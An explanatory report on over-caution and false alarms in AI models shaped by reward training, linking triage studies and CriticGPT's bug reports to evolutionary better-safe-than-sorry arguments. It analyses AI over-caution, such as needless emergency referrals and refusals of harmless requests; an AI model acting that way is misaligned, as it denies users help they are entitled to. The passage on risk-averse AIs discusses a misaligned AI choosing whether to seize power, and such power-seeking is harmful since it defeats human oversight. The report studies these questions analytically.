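# Over-caution and false alarms in AI models trained on reward

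## What false alarms and over-caution are, and how models are trained

An AI model that people use to spot danger can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm over something harmless. A medical assistant that sends every headache patient to the emergency room will never miss a brain haemorrhage, but it will be wrong about nearly everyone it sends. Whether that is a fault depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Over-caution means raising more false alarms than the actual harms of the two errors justify. Developers now shape most language models partly by reward training, in which they score the model's own outputs and adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This training responds to how much each error lowers the score, which is different from how often the model is right. The question is whether reward training makes models raise too many alarms.

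The headache case is realistic. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 real descriptions of symptoms from an online community, giving each description to each model ten times. The models chose between emergency care, an ordinary doctor's visit and waiting at home, and two physicians decided the right answers. GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode got 217 of its 450 answers wrong, and in 216 of those it recommended more urgent care than the physicians thought necessary, which is called over-triage. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) gave 566 invented telephone cases to GPT-5.2 without any medical guidelines. It over-triaged 44% of them and under-triaged 10%. However, the developers of a competing system ran this test, on cases written around the guidelines their system follows.

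Other tests give different results. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports over-triage of only 5 to 7% for ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on questions about breathing problems. Gemini and Grok under-triaged more often than they over-triaged. None of these figures shows that reward training is the cause, because developers combine several methods to train such models.

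### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes

In this report, an alarm is any act that treats a case as dangerous or too uncertain: a warning, a refusal, a reported bug, an extra check, or an abstention (declining to answer, or saying "I don't know"). A chatbot that refuses a harmless request has therefore raised a false alarm. Every case falls into one of four categories.

| | The case was dangerous | The case was harmless or answerable |
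|---|---|---|
| **The model raised an alarm** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The model raised no alarm** | Miss | Correct pass |

Accuracy is the share of hits and correct passes among all cases. It counts misses and false alarms alike, so two models with the same accuracy can behave quite differently. Kopka and colleagues' results give an example if the advice is reduced to a choice between seeing a doctor and staying at home. Of each model's 450 answers, 320 concerned people who needed a doctor and 130 people who did not. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's rounded rates. The last column uses invented weights of 5 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm.

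| Model | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 130 | 71% | 130 |
| o3-mini | 22 | 108 | 71% | 218 |
| o4-mini-high | 45 | 66 | 75% | 291 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo never advised anyone to stay at home. o3-mini occasionally did, sometimes wrongly, but the two models were equally accurate. When a missed case counts five times as much as a false alarm, the most accurate of the three models also has the highest total penalty. If false alarms counted more than missed cases, the order would be reversed.

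The counts also depend on what one calls an alarm. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on a scale of four levels, from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department". When patients could safely have stayed at home, the tool recommended something more urgent in 83 of 128 answers, mostly a scheduled visit to a doctor. It sent none of these patients to an emergency department. But it also failed to send 33 of 64 emergencies there, and advised them to see a doctor within a day or two. Someone who counts any advice to see a doctor as an alarm will find the tool jumpy, and someone who counts only emergency referrals will find it complacent. (The figure for emergencies rests on just two conditions, and 28 of the 33 misses came from one of them, an asthma attack. The tool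 caught all 128 presentations of textbook emergencies such as stroke.)

### Three meanings of "cautious"

Suppose a patient's headache has a 2% chance of being caused by a haemorrhage. A model may send her to hospital because it puts the chance at 30%. In that case, the model's error is overestimating the danger.

Another model may correctly put the chance at 2% and still send her to hospital, because its decision threshold is 1%. The decision threshold is the probability of danger above which a model raises an alarm. Whether that threshold is appropriate depends on the error-cost ratio, which is the harm of a miss divided by the harm of a false alarm. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless referral, for instance, the threshold that minimizes total harm is about 9%.

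Both of these models send the patient to hospital, so she cannot tell them apart. To distinguish them, a tester has to obtain the estimate and the decision separately. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) did this in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or what would follow, and asked for a recommendation in a separate query. They then worked out which error-cost ratio would best explain the recommendations, given the model's own estimates.

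"Cautious" can also mean preferring a small sure gain to a larger gamble. Somebody who takes $40 for certain over a coin toss for $100 or nothing gives up $10 on average for the sake of safety, and she need not be mistaken about the coin. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), an essay by the philosophers Thornley and MacAskill, recommends training AIs to have this preference about resources such as money and computing power. Their worry is an AI with goals that its developers never intended, which has to choose between working for pay and trying to seize power. If an extra dollar is always worth the same to this AI, and it gives itself an even chance of success, only an offer of more than half the universe's resources would keep it at work. So they propose a utility function that flattens out as wealth grows:

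u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, and α sets how quickly extra dollars lose their value. With α = 0.01, the sure $40 has a utility of 0.33 and the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.32, so the AI takes the $40. It would also prefer a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe. The proposal is meant to give the AI such preferences so that people could buy its cooperation cheaply.

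Thornley and MacAskill concede some limits. An AI that is nearly certain of winning would still rebel, and an AI with too high an α would rather steal $10 with near certainty than earn $394 with a probability of 51%. On usefulness, they reply that an employer can pay a risk-averse AI in a way that encourages it to take risks with the employer's money, much as hedge funds do with their traders.

This kind of risk aversion does not by itself produce false alarms. A triage assistant could have these preferences about its own wealth and still judge and refer patients as before. But Thornley and MacAskill suggest that training an AI to avoid gambles might make it timid in general, and they want experiments to find out whether it does. Otherwise, their proposal doesn't concern the two kinds of caution that fill emergency rooms, which are overestimating danger and acting on a low probability of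 it.

### When many false alarms are too many

Many false alarms do not necessarily mean over-caution. If a hospital considers a missed emergency ten times as bad as a needless referral, it should refer every patient who has a 10% chance of being an emergency. Nine in ten of those referrals will be false alarms, but each is the right decision given how the hospital weighs the two errors.

Whether a triage decision is over-cautious depends on whose priorities are used to judge it, so a charge of over-caution is incomplete until it specifies them. Yamin and colleagues argue that there is "no universally correct utility function" for triage. A crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic, an anxious parent at midnight and a public insurer could all reasonably want different trade-offs. The models' defaults don't provide a common standard either. When Yamin and colleagues left the priorities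 unstated, the error-cost ratios they recovered differed widely between models and shifted with how much reasoning a model did before answering.

Published error rates depend on someone's judgment about how bad each kind of error is. Janiszewski and colleagues measured their 44% over-triage rate against commercial nursing guidelines, whose writers had already decided which symptoms warrant an ambulance and which can wait. When the testers pasted the relevant guideline into the prompt, over-triage fell to 4% and under-triage to 5%. Some of that improvement may reflect added medical knowledge, but some presumably reflects only that the prompt now included the thresholds the guideline's writers had chosen.

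False alarms in medicine can cause harm, though Kopka and colleagues agree that some over-triage is preferable to missing emergencies. The harms they list are crowded emergency departments that serve other patients worse, more anxiety in people already prone to it, and users who learn that every minor symptom needs a doctor. If a model recommends a doctor to everybody, its recommendation also carries no information about who needs one.

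Poor discrimination also causes false alarms, and it is easy to mistake for over-caution. A model that couldn't tell at all which of Kopka's cases need a doctor could only send everyone or no one. Since 32 of the 45 cases do need a doctor, sending everyone is the better policy if a miss is more than about 0.4 times as bad as a false alarm (13 divided by 32). That model would raise every possible false alarm, yet by most people's weighing of the two errors it wouldn't be over-cautious. Its false alarms would come from its inability to tell the cases apart, and raising its threshold for an alarm would only make its results worse. On the same cases, o3 also caught every one that needed a doctor, but it correctly raised no alarm in 13% of its answers to the self-care cases. The difference shows how much better discrimination can reduce false alarms without adding misses.

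### What the model learns from

A language model starts as a network trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through further training, using methods that differ in what the model learns from.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with example answers, written by people or by another model, and train the model to reproduce them. The model assigns a probability to each successive word of the example, and the lower that probability, the larger the correction. Training doesn't use the model's own answers, so nobody scores them as misses or false alarms. If the examples send most people with headaches to hospital, the model learns to do the same. The harm done by each kind of error affects training only if the people who wrote or chose the examples took it into account.

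Reward training from human preferences begins with people comparing two answers to the same prompt and marking the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on these choices. It gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores predicts which answer people would prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Each score is a single number that estimates human approval, so it also reflects how bad raters consider one kind of error relative to another. Perhaps without thinking about it, they may mind careless reassurance more than a needless trip to the doctor, or the other way round.

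When a program can check the answers to a task, developers don't need raters. The program compares the model's final answer with a key or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and the resulting score, often 1 for right and 0 for wrong, is the training signal. On a yes-or-no question about danger, this scoring treats a missed danger and a false alarm as equally bad, however much harm each does outside training. A designer can weight the errors differently, for example by scoring a missed emergency −10 and a needless referral −1.

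Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) in 2024 as a way to turn scores into corrections. The model answers one prompt several times, and each answer's training signal is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose the case is harmless, and six of eight answers raise an alarm and score 0, while the other two do not and score 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer receives +1.73 and each false alarm −0.58. If all eight answers raise an alarm, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

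On yes-or-no questions, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the ratio a designer sets between the penalties for false alarms and missed dangers. Each case is either dangerous or harmless, so its eight answers can contain only one kind of error. Making the penalty for that error ten times larger also makes the standard deviation ten times larger, so the signals stay the same. Some later variants of GRPO omit the division, which lets the ratio affect training.

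In the better-safe-than-sorry argument, philosophers and biologists first claimed that natural selection can favour a cautious but error-prone way of forming beliefs over a more accurate one. Reward training might do the same. Critics reply that success favours accurate judgement combined with a cautious rule for acting. A contrary view is that reward training makes models too bold, so that they guess when they should abstain.

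## The view that success favours frequent false alarms

The best-known form of the better-safe-than-sorry argument came out of a dispute about whether human beings could be irrational. Psychologists had found that people make certain mistakes in reasoning again and again. In one experiment, 128 university students had to pick the cards they would need to see in order to test a simple "if ... then" rule, and only five picked correctly. Some philosophers replied that such experiments must be flawed or misinterpreted. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, pieced together one version of this reply from hints by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and other writers:

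1. True beliefs generally help an animal to cope with its surroundings, so natural selection favours ways of forming beliefs that mostly yield true ones.
2. A way of forming beliefs that mostly yields true ones is rational.
3. So natural selection favours rational ways of forming beliefs.

Stich rejected both premises. His case against the idea that selection favours mostly true beliefs is the better-safe-than-sorry argument.

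### Rats, toads and poisonous food

In 1985 Stich used the example of experiments by John Garcia and his co-workers, who gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then enough radiation to make them ill. After a single episode the rats strongly avoided that flavour. Other laboratories got the same result when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. The rats did not learn to avoid the cage they had eaten in, or food pellets of an unusual size. If they had eaten two things before falling ill, they were more likely to avoid the unfamiliar one than the one they had eaten last. A rat therefore behaves as though it believes anything with the suspect taste will make it deathly ill.

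In the laboratory this belief is false, because the radiation caused the illness. Stich suspected that it is usually false in the wild too, since rats probably catch most of their illnesses from viruses and bacteria that don't travel in distinctively flavoured food. He acknowledged that he had no figures for this, but argued that biologists would not be puzzled if he were right. A very cautious strategy could be wrong most of the time and still leave a rat better off, because it would be right on the occasions that matter most.

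One might object that an aversion isn't a belief, so the rats have made no error of judgement. Stich answered that selection could produce mostly false beliefs in the same way it produces aversions to mostly harmless foods. His answer shows how error-prone beliefs might evolve, but not that the rats have such beliefs.

He also denied that a mostly accurate strategy is always rational. One species of toad learns after a single taste to leave a noxious millipede alone, yet it will swallow metal pellets rolled past it until it is too heavy to jump. Its way of judging food works well on the things toads normally meet but badly on pellets, because they have no taste. The toad's mistakes are misses, not false alarms, so a history of selection doesn't guarantee caution about every danger.

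The example that later writers usually discuss is an animal that eats many kinds of food and has to judge whether a new one is poisonous. Stich (1990), in *The Fragmentation of Reason*, pointed out that if it wrongly takes a food to be poisonous, it passes up something it could have eaten. If it wrongly takes a food to be safe, it risks illness or death. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

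1. Natural selection acts on ways of forming beliefs only through their effects on survival and reproduction.
2. In some judgements that an animal has to make repeatedly, one kind of error does much more harm than the other.
3. The evidence is uncertain, so the animal can avoid more of the harmful errors only by making more of the cheap ones.
4. If the difference in harm is large enough, an animal that makes many cheap errors will leave more offspring than one that makes fewer errors overall.
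5. So natural selection can favour a less accurate way of forming beliefs over a more accurate one.

Stich doesn't state the premise about uncertain evidence, but the argument depends on it. An animal that could recognise every poison by sight would gain nothing from avoiding harmless food.

Bence Nanay gives a more vivid example of the argument in *The selective advantage of representing correctly* (2023), which quotes Stich's remark that "it is often better to be safe (and wrong) than sorry". One mouse runs from anything that approaches, including the shadow of a plane. Another runs only if the thing approaching smells like a cat and has visible whiskers. The first mouse is wrong most of the time, but it is more likely to survive where there are plenty of cats without whiskers.

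Dennett accepted that false beliefs can be an advantage, and described an animal that benefits from believing it can't beat some rivals it could in fact beat, but he thought such cases rare. Nanay finds this reply questionable, though he also describes places where the jumpy mouse would do worse, such as those where running burns a lot of energy and food is scarce. Neither of them counts the cases. The philosopher Richard Feldman objected that some of Stich's criticisms relied on unproven interpretations of the psychology experiments, but he too concluded that natural selection need not favour mainly reliable ways of forming beliefs.

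Calling the jumpy mouse unreliable is also somewhat ambiguous. Nanay borrows a distinction from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Cartesian reliability, called precision in machine learning, is the probability that there is a cat, given that the mouse believes there is one. Jamesian reliability, called recall, is the probability that the mouse believes there is a cat, given that there is one. The jumpy mouse has low Cartesian and high Jamesian reliability. Still, it can be less accurate overall than its rival and survive longer.

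### The smoke detector principle and error management theory

People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn the toast because they want it to go off in a fire. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies the same reasoning to the body's defences, such as anxiety, pain, vomiting and coughing. These responses usually do little harm, while failing to respond to a real danger can be catastrophic. So we should expect a well-designed body to produce many responses that turn out to be unnecessary.

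Nesse describes an animal that hears a noise which might be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories and prevents a loss of 10,000 calories if the lion is there, so the animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Nesse infers that 99% of its flights will be false alarms and nonetheless normal. That figure holds only when the chance of a lion is exactly 1%. The chance will be much higher for some noises, so the share of false alarms among all its flights will be below 99%. Nesse also notes that better information would let the animal cut its false alarms without running more risk.

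Doctors can often suppress a fever or a cough safely because the body's defences are often stronger than they need to be. But suppressing a cough after surgery occasionally leads to pneumonia. A doctor who looked only at the many patients who did well without coughing might conclude that coughing was useless.

*Error management theory* (2000), by the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss, extends this reasoning to people's judgements of one another. They argued that in ancestral conditions, a man who wrongly inferred that a woman was interested wasted some courtship, while one who overlooked real interest lost a chance to reproduce. A woman who wrongly inferred that a man meant to stay could be abandoned, while one who overlooked a real commitment mostly faced a delay. They therefore predicted that men would overestimate women's sexual interest and that women would underestimate men's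 willingness to commit, and they reported evidence for both. Other psychologists have used the theory to explain why people overestimate the danger from snakes, or expect an approaching sound to arrive sooner than it does.

Error management theory predicts a bias towards the less harmful error, which isn't always the cautious one. A man who mistakes ordinary politeness for romantic interest, for example, is not erring on the side of caution. If false alarms did more harm than misses, the same argument would predict too few alarms.

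False alarms can also become more harmful with repetition. *The evolution of personality disorders*, a review that uses the smoke detector principle to explain neuroticism, makes the general point that selection reduces the net harm of mistakes, not their number. But the review also notes that an overactive alarm system wastes an animal's energy, interferes with everything else the animal does and damages its body in the long run. One needless flight from a noise uses 100 calories, but a lifetime of needless flights may do much more harm than the sum of the individual flights.

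### When an alarm is worth raising

The decision threshold follows from comparing the expected cost of raising an alarm with the expected cost of staying silent. Let p be the probability that a case is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. An alarm is a mistake only if the case is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Silence is a mistake only if the case is dangerous, so its expected cost is pM. Raising the alarm is therefore the cheaper choice when

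(1 − p)F < pM

Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), and dividing by F + M gives the threshold:

p > F / (F + M)

The threshold equals 1/(1 + M/F), so it depends only on how bad a miss (M) is relative to a false alarm (F). It is 50% when the two errors are equally bad, 5% when a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and 1% when a miss is 99 times as bad.

F and M measure how much worse a wrong response is than the right one. Fleeing from a real lion also uses 100 calories, so in Nesse's example a miss loses 10,000 − 100 = 9,900 calories more than a hit, and a false alarm uses 100 calories more than staying put. The formula gives 100/10,000, which is his 1%. F can include lost opportunities. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* models how animals respond to other species' warnings. In its model, an animal that flees unnecessarily uses energy and loses the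 chance to keep feeding.

This example shows how much the policy with the lowest total penalty can differ from the most accurate one. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 cases are dangerous, and that the penalty is 19 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. Raising an alarm then lowers the expected penalty whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. The only evidence is a cue, which is strong in 60% of dangerous cases and 2% of safe ones, weak in 30% and 28%, and absent in 10% and 70%.

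| Cue | Dangerous cases | Safe cases | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60 | 18 | 76.9% |
| Weak | 30 | 252 | 10.6% |
| None | 10 | 630 | 1.6% |

The weak cue is poor evidence, since nearly nine in ten of the cases that show it are safe. It should still trigger an alarm, because the 10.6% chance of danger is above the threshold. The next table compares four policies on the same 1,000 cases.

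| When the alarm goes off | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 0 | 90% | 1.90 |
| On the strong cue only | 40 | 18 | 94.2% | 0.778 |
| On either cue | 10 | 270 | 72% | 0.46 |
| Always | 0 | 900 | 10% | 0.90 |

Responding to either cue produces the smallest total loss, although three in four of its alarms are false and it is less accurate than never raising an alarm. Compared with responding only to the strong cue, it adds 252 false alarms, for a loss of 252, and prevents 30 misses, which would have meant a loss of 570. If these losses were in offspring, an animal would do better by responding to either cue, despite the lower accuracy.

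The result depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss were less than 8.4 times as bad, it would be better to respond only to the strong cue. If it were more than 63 times as bad, the alarm should always go off. At a ratio of 19, always raising the alarm would be over-cautious, because it would add 630 false alarms and prevent only ten more misses.

An animal in this example could know that the weak cue means a 10.6% chance of danger and flee anyway, without holding any false belief. The philosopher Christopher Stephens has replied to Stich that selection favours this combination of accurate judgement and cautious action.

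### Frogs that risk being wrong

Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, give a mathematical model in which error-prone believers are fitter than error-free ones. They begin with a case where accuracy always wins. A creature judges whether something is true and benefits from judging correctly. Let p be the probability that it is true, b₁ the benefit of believing it when it is true, and b₂ the benefit of disbelieving it when it is false. If e₁ and e₂ are the probabilities of error in the two situations, the creature loses on average

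p·b₁·e₁ + (1 − p)·b₂·e₂

Reducing either probability of error while the other stays the same always helps, however unequal the benefits are. The better-safe-than-sorry argument therefore depends on a trade-off between the two, as in the cue example. For the judgement "this is dangerous", b₁ is 19 and b₂ is 1. Responding to the weak cue as well as the strong one lowers e₁ from 0.4 to 0.1 but raises e₂ from 0.02 to 0.3, and the average loss falls from 0.778 to 0.46.

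Roche and Sober then compare two frogs that form different beliefs about the same things. Small metal pellets sometimes fly past the frogs, and swallowing one is harmful. The safe frog asks only whether something is a fly-or-pellet. It is never wrong about this, but it eats flies and pellets alike. The risky frog tries to tell them apart and eats only what it takes to be a fly. It mistakes a fly for a pellet with probability e₁ and a pellet for a fly with probability e₂. It is fitter than the safe frog when

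c·s₂·(1 − e₂) > b·s₁·e₁

Here c is the harm of swallowing a pellet, b is the benefit of eating a fly, s₂ is the probability of meeting a pellet, and s₁ is the probability of meeting a fly. The left side is the harm the risky frog avoids by refusing pellets, and the right side is the food it loses by refusing flies.

In their numerical example, frogs meet pellets five-eighths of the time and flies one-eighth of the time. A pellet does 80 units of harm, and a fly is worth 2 units of food. If the risky frog is wrong about 90% of flies and 90% of pellets, it still avoids 80 × 5/8 × 0.1 = 5 units of harm and loses only 2 × 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.225 units of food. It is fitter than the safe frog at any error rate below 200/201.

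The safe frog is a weak competitor, though, because it swallows every pellet it meets. With these numbers, a frog that refused both flies and pellets would beat it by almost 50 units, and the risky frog would itself do better with fewer errors. The model shows that a frog can gain by drawing a useful distinction, even if it often gets the distinction wrong. The gain doesn't require false alarms to be less harmful than swallowed pellets. If a pellet did only as much harm as a fly did good, the risky frog could still win where pellets were far more common than flies.

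Roche and Sober call their result a possibility claim and do not say that any actual organism follows the risky strategy. But they think the conditions for it are probably common, because many animals live where most things are bad to eat and a bad meal does more harm than a good one does good.

### From natural selection to reward

Stich, Nesse, Haselton and Buss, and Roche and Sober all make their claims about organisms that evolved. The general claim about AI, that reward training makes models raise too many alarms, is an extrapolation from their work. It replaces offspring with reward:

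1. Reward training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, whether or not it is accurate.
2. The reward takes off much more for a miss than for a false alarm.
3. The model can't tell all the dangerous cases from the harmless ones.
4. So training can favour a policy with many false alarms over a more accurate one.

As with the hospital's referrals, many false alarms don't by themselves make a model over-cautious. It becomes over-cautious if the reward penalises false alarms less than their harm to users warrants.

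Suppose that users in the cue example lose 19 from a miss and 1 from a false alarm, but the developers' reward deducts 19 for a miss and only 0.1 for a false alarm. The model then maximises reward by raising the alarm whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.5%. Even a case with no cue has a 1.6% chance of being dangerous, so the model earns the most reward by always raising the alarm. This loses an average of 0.09 in reward per case, compared with 0.217 if it raises the alarm only when at least one cue is present. Users, however, lose an average of 0.90 per case instead of 0.46.

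A smaller mistake in the reward might do no harm. If the developers set the penalty for a false alarm at 0.5, the best policy would still be to respond to either cue. That policy changes only when the penalty falls below about 0.30. The effect of such a mistake therefore depends on how many cases lie between the right threshold and the wrong one.

Developers could plausibly make this kind of mistake. Raters may notice a missed danger more easily than needless warnings, because a missed danger may end in an identifiable disaster, while the harm of needless warnings is spread thinly over many users. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot's refusals of harmless requests. But raters may also find needless warnings irritating and mark them down. The argument also assumes that the penalties reach the training signal, but the standard form of GRPO cancels the ratio between them on yes-or-no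 questions.

### Models trained to find bugs in code

A security hole that a model misses in code review could do serious damage, while a programmer can often dismiss a mistaken bug report in a minute. One might therefore expect developers to reward models for finding bugs and tolerate some false reports.

In 2024, OpenAI trained models for this task to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers, who often overlook mistakes in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting model, CriticGPT, which belonged to the GPT-4 family. CriticGPT read a question and an answer containing code, then commented on passages it flagged as faulty.

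For most of the training data, contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs and described each one. They then compared several critiques of the altered code, recording whether each critique had caught the inserted bug, whether it contained any fake problems or nitpicks, and how good it was overall. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings and used that model to train the critic.

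Parts of this set-up might encourage false alarms. Nearly all the training code had something wrong with it, so the critic was seldom trained on code that deserved no comment. The contractors also agreed more often about whether a critique had caught the known bug than about whether it contained nitpicks. If they disagree about what counts as a false alarm, the reward may penalise false alarms less consistently than missed bugs. But the researchers had told the contractors to prefer accurate, concise critiques that avoided nitpicks, so false alarms were still penalised.

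McAleese and colleagues found the trade-off that the better-safe-than-sorry argument depends on. Models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones, and longer critiques contained more of both. Human reviewers, who typically spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code, made far fewer unfounded complaints than the models but missed more of the inserted bugs.

A single critique could contain both a real problem and a false alarm. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function meant to open only files inside a particular directory. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that an attacker could get round the check by giving another directory a similar name. It also warned that opening the file in read-only mode could create "unintended vulnerabilities", which overstated the problem.

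However, the critic trained by reinforcement learning alone was more conservative than the standard ChatGPT when researchers tested it on mistakes that people had already found in ordinary ChatGPT answers. Its complaints were more often right, but it missed more mistakes. The researchers thought it missed more partly because it had received less training than the standard ChatGPT. Compared with a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale, the critic was more often right and also missed fewer mistakes. In that comparison, training improved its ability to tell good code from bad and didn't merely shift its threshold for complaining.

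This result is compatible with the better-safe-than-sorry argument, because the contractors were supposed to mark down false reports. But it does not support the stronger claim that reward training makes models over-cautious whatever the reward penalises.

McAleese and colleagues then added a search step that let them adjust the number of alarms after training. The critic generated 28 candidate critiques of a piece of code, and the program chose the one with the highest value of

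reward-model score + λ × number of highlighted passages

Each highlighted passage carries a complaint, so λ works like a penalty or a bonus for each alarm. Raising λ made the critiques more complete but also produced more spurious claims. For the main version of CriticGPT, the researchers chose a middle setting that gave about four highlighted passages per critique. They said they didn't know which setting would be best for training later models. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of human ratings for every setting and train a model on each, which was too expensive.

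The harm a false report does also depends on what happens to it. When contractors wrote their own reviews starting from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some of them. The joint reviews were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks. A lower threshold for reporting is easier to accept when a person can delete bad comments. The same false reports could do more damage if a program acted on every comment automatically.

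CriticGPT's caution also reflected the inserted bugs it was trained on. It learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among them, even though ChatGPT made such errors in ordinary use. Like Stich's toad, it was worse at noticing problems unlike those that had shaped it. The evaluation also used mostly short snippets, so it provides little evidence about reviewers that search a whole software project.

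In another test, the researchers gave the critic trained only by reinforcement learning a set of ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. About three in four of the critic's alarms therefore found nothing that serious, though some may have identified minor faults. Whether those alarms were worth raising depends on how the value of a reviewer's time compares with the harm of leaving a bad answer in the training data.

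## The view that success favours accurate judgement and a cautious rule for acting

If missing a predator is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, an animal does best to run whenever the chance of a predator is above 5%. It can therefore hear a rustle, correctly put the chance at 10%, and run away. Critics of the better-safe-than-sorry argument think it overlooks this possibility. Stich showed that frequent false alarms can be advantageous and concluded that frequent false beliefs can be too, but this follows only if an animal needs the false beliefs to raise the alarms.

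People look before they cross a road even when they are almost sure that nothing is coming. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, use this habit to separate what someone believes from what she does. A pedestrian who looks both ways believes only that a car might be coming, which is true even if the road is empty. If she had to bet her life on whether a car was coming, she might well bet that there was none. Either wrong bet would kill her, so her choice would show only what she thought more likely. When she crosses the road, however, a needless look wastes a second, while failing to look could kill her. Stich's omnivore could likewise leave a strange food alone without having decided that it is poisonous.

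However, both kinds of animal can behave in exactly the same way. Suppose one animal estimates danger accurately and runs when its estimate is above 5%. Another multiplies the odds of danger (the chance of danger divided by the chance of safety) by 19 and runs when it believes danger is more likely than not. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, which the second animal turns into even odds, so both start to run at the same point. When the second animal hears the rustle, it wrongly puts the chance of a predator at 68%, but both animals run. If this is the only decision they face and the harm from each kind of mistake never changes, selection favours neither. Reward training would also favour neither if it scored only a model's alarms and always used the same two penalties.

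Stephens (2001) replied to Stich in *When Is It Selectively Advantageous to Have True Beliefs?* He argues that selection favours reliable ways of forming beliefs in many circumstances, but not all. Nanay takes the name of the better-safe-than-sorry argument from him.

Stich could accept that. On Boucher's reading in *Evolutionary debunking arguments, commonsense and scepticism* (2020), Stich never claimed that reliable ways of forming beliefs are rare, only that nobody can assume in advance that selection will produce them. Boucher also discusses the philosophers Paul Griffiths and John Wilkins' point that selection for reproduction doesn't rule out selection for true beliefs. Hearts help animals reproduce by pumping blood, and brains could likewise help them reproduce by forming true beliefs. Boucher agrees, but adds that a system can have the function of finding the truth and still be very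 unreliable. So the disagreement is mostly about which circumstances favour accuracy and how common they are.

### One estimate serves many decisions

The accurate animal gains its advantage when the harm done by errors varies. Suppose it hears the same rustle in two places. In the open, a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Beside its burrow, it can often escape after a late start, so a miss is only 4 times as bad. The chance of a predator is 10% in both places. The table gives the harm in units of one false alarm.

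| | In the open | Beside the burrow |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss | 19 | 4 |
| Decision threshold | 5% | 20% |
| Expected cost of running | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected cost of staying | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Better choice | Run | Stay |

The accurate animal keeps its estimate of 10% and changes its threshold for running. The exaggerating animal believes the chance is 68% in both places, so it always runs, and beside the burrow it loses 0.9 instead of 0.4. To do as well as the accurate animal, it would have to multiply the odds by 4 beside the burrow and by 19 in the open, and so believe different things about the same rustle depending on where it stood. An inherited exaggeration could take many generations to correct, while an animal that learned the exaggeration would have to learn again.

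Giving the animal that exaggerates danger a sensible threshold doesn't help. If it ran whenever its inflated estimate was above 5%, it would run from anything with a true chance of danger above about 0.3%, because it would count the harm of a miss twice, once in the estimate and again in the threshold.

The animal with accurate judgement also has to learn that a miss has become less serious, but it doesn't have to relearn how often a rustle means a predator.

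The harm from a mistake can also differ between decisions made at the same moment. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that a patient's headache comes from a haemorrhage. She might order a scan at any chance above 5%, but operate without a scan only if the chance were above 50%. With an accurate estimate, she orders the scan and doesn't operate. If she inflated the 10% to 68% so that she never failed to order a needed scan, she would also operate.

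An accurate estimate is also useful to other people. If a model estimates a 10% risk, an anxious parent and a doctor in a crowded emergency department can each apply their own threshold to it. Neither could work out that estimate if the model only advised going to hospital.

A regular exaggeration is also hard to keep up, because whatever receives it can learn to correct for it. McKay and Dennett imagine an alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes fast during the night to give its owner extra time. It works until she finds out and starts subtracting the ten minutes. The nervous system makes similar corrections. People who wear lenses that invert or distort what they see are badly disabled at first, but within a few days they get about normally. McKay and Dennett conclude that a part of the brain can go on sending false signals only if whatever receives them has little memory of where they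 came from, or little ability to change how much weight it gives them.

If the exaggerating animal can learn from experience, it may discover that only one in ten of the rustles it rates at 68% comes from a predator. It could then learn to treat 68% as if it meant 10%. It would still exaggerate, but the exaggeration would no longer make it cautious.

### Accuracy about what guides an action

Nanay agrees with Stich that selection doesn't favour accuracy in general, but argues that it favours accuracy in representations that directly guide an action. His example is an organism that can digest only apples and finds them by looking for things that are red and round. How well this works depends on its surroundings. Where there are poisonous red mushrooms, the organism is poisoned, and where many of the apples are green, it goes hungry.

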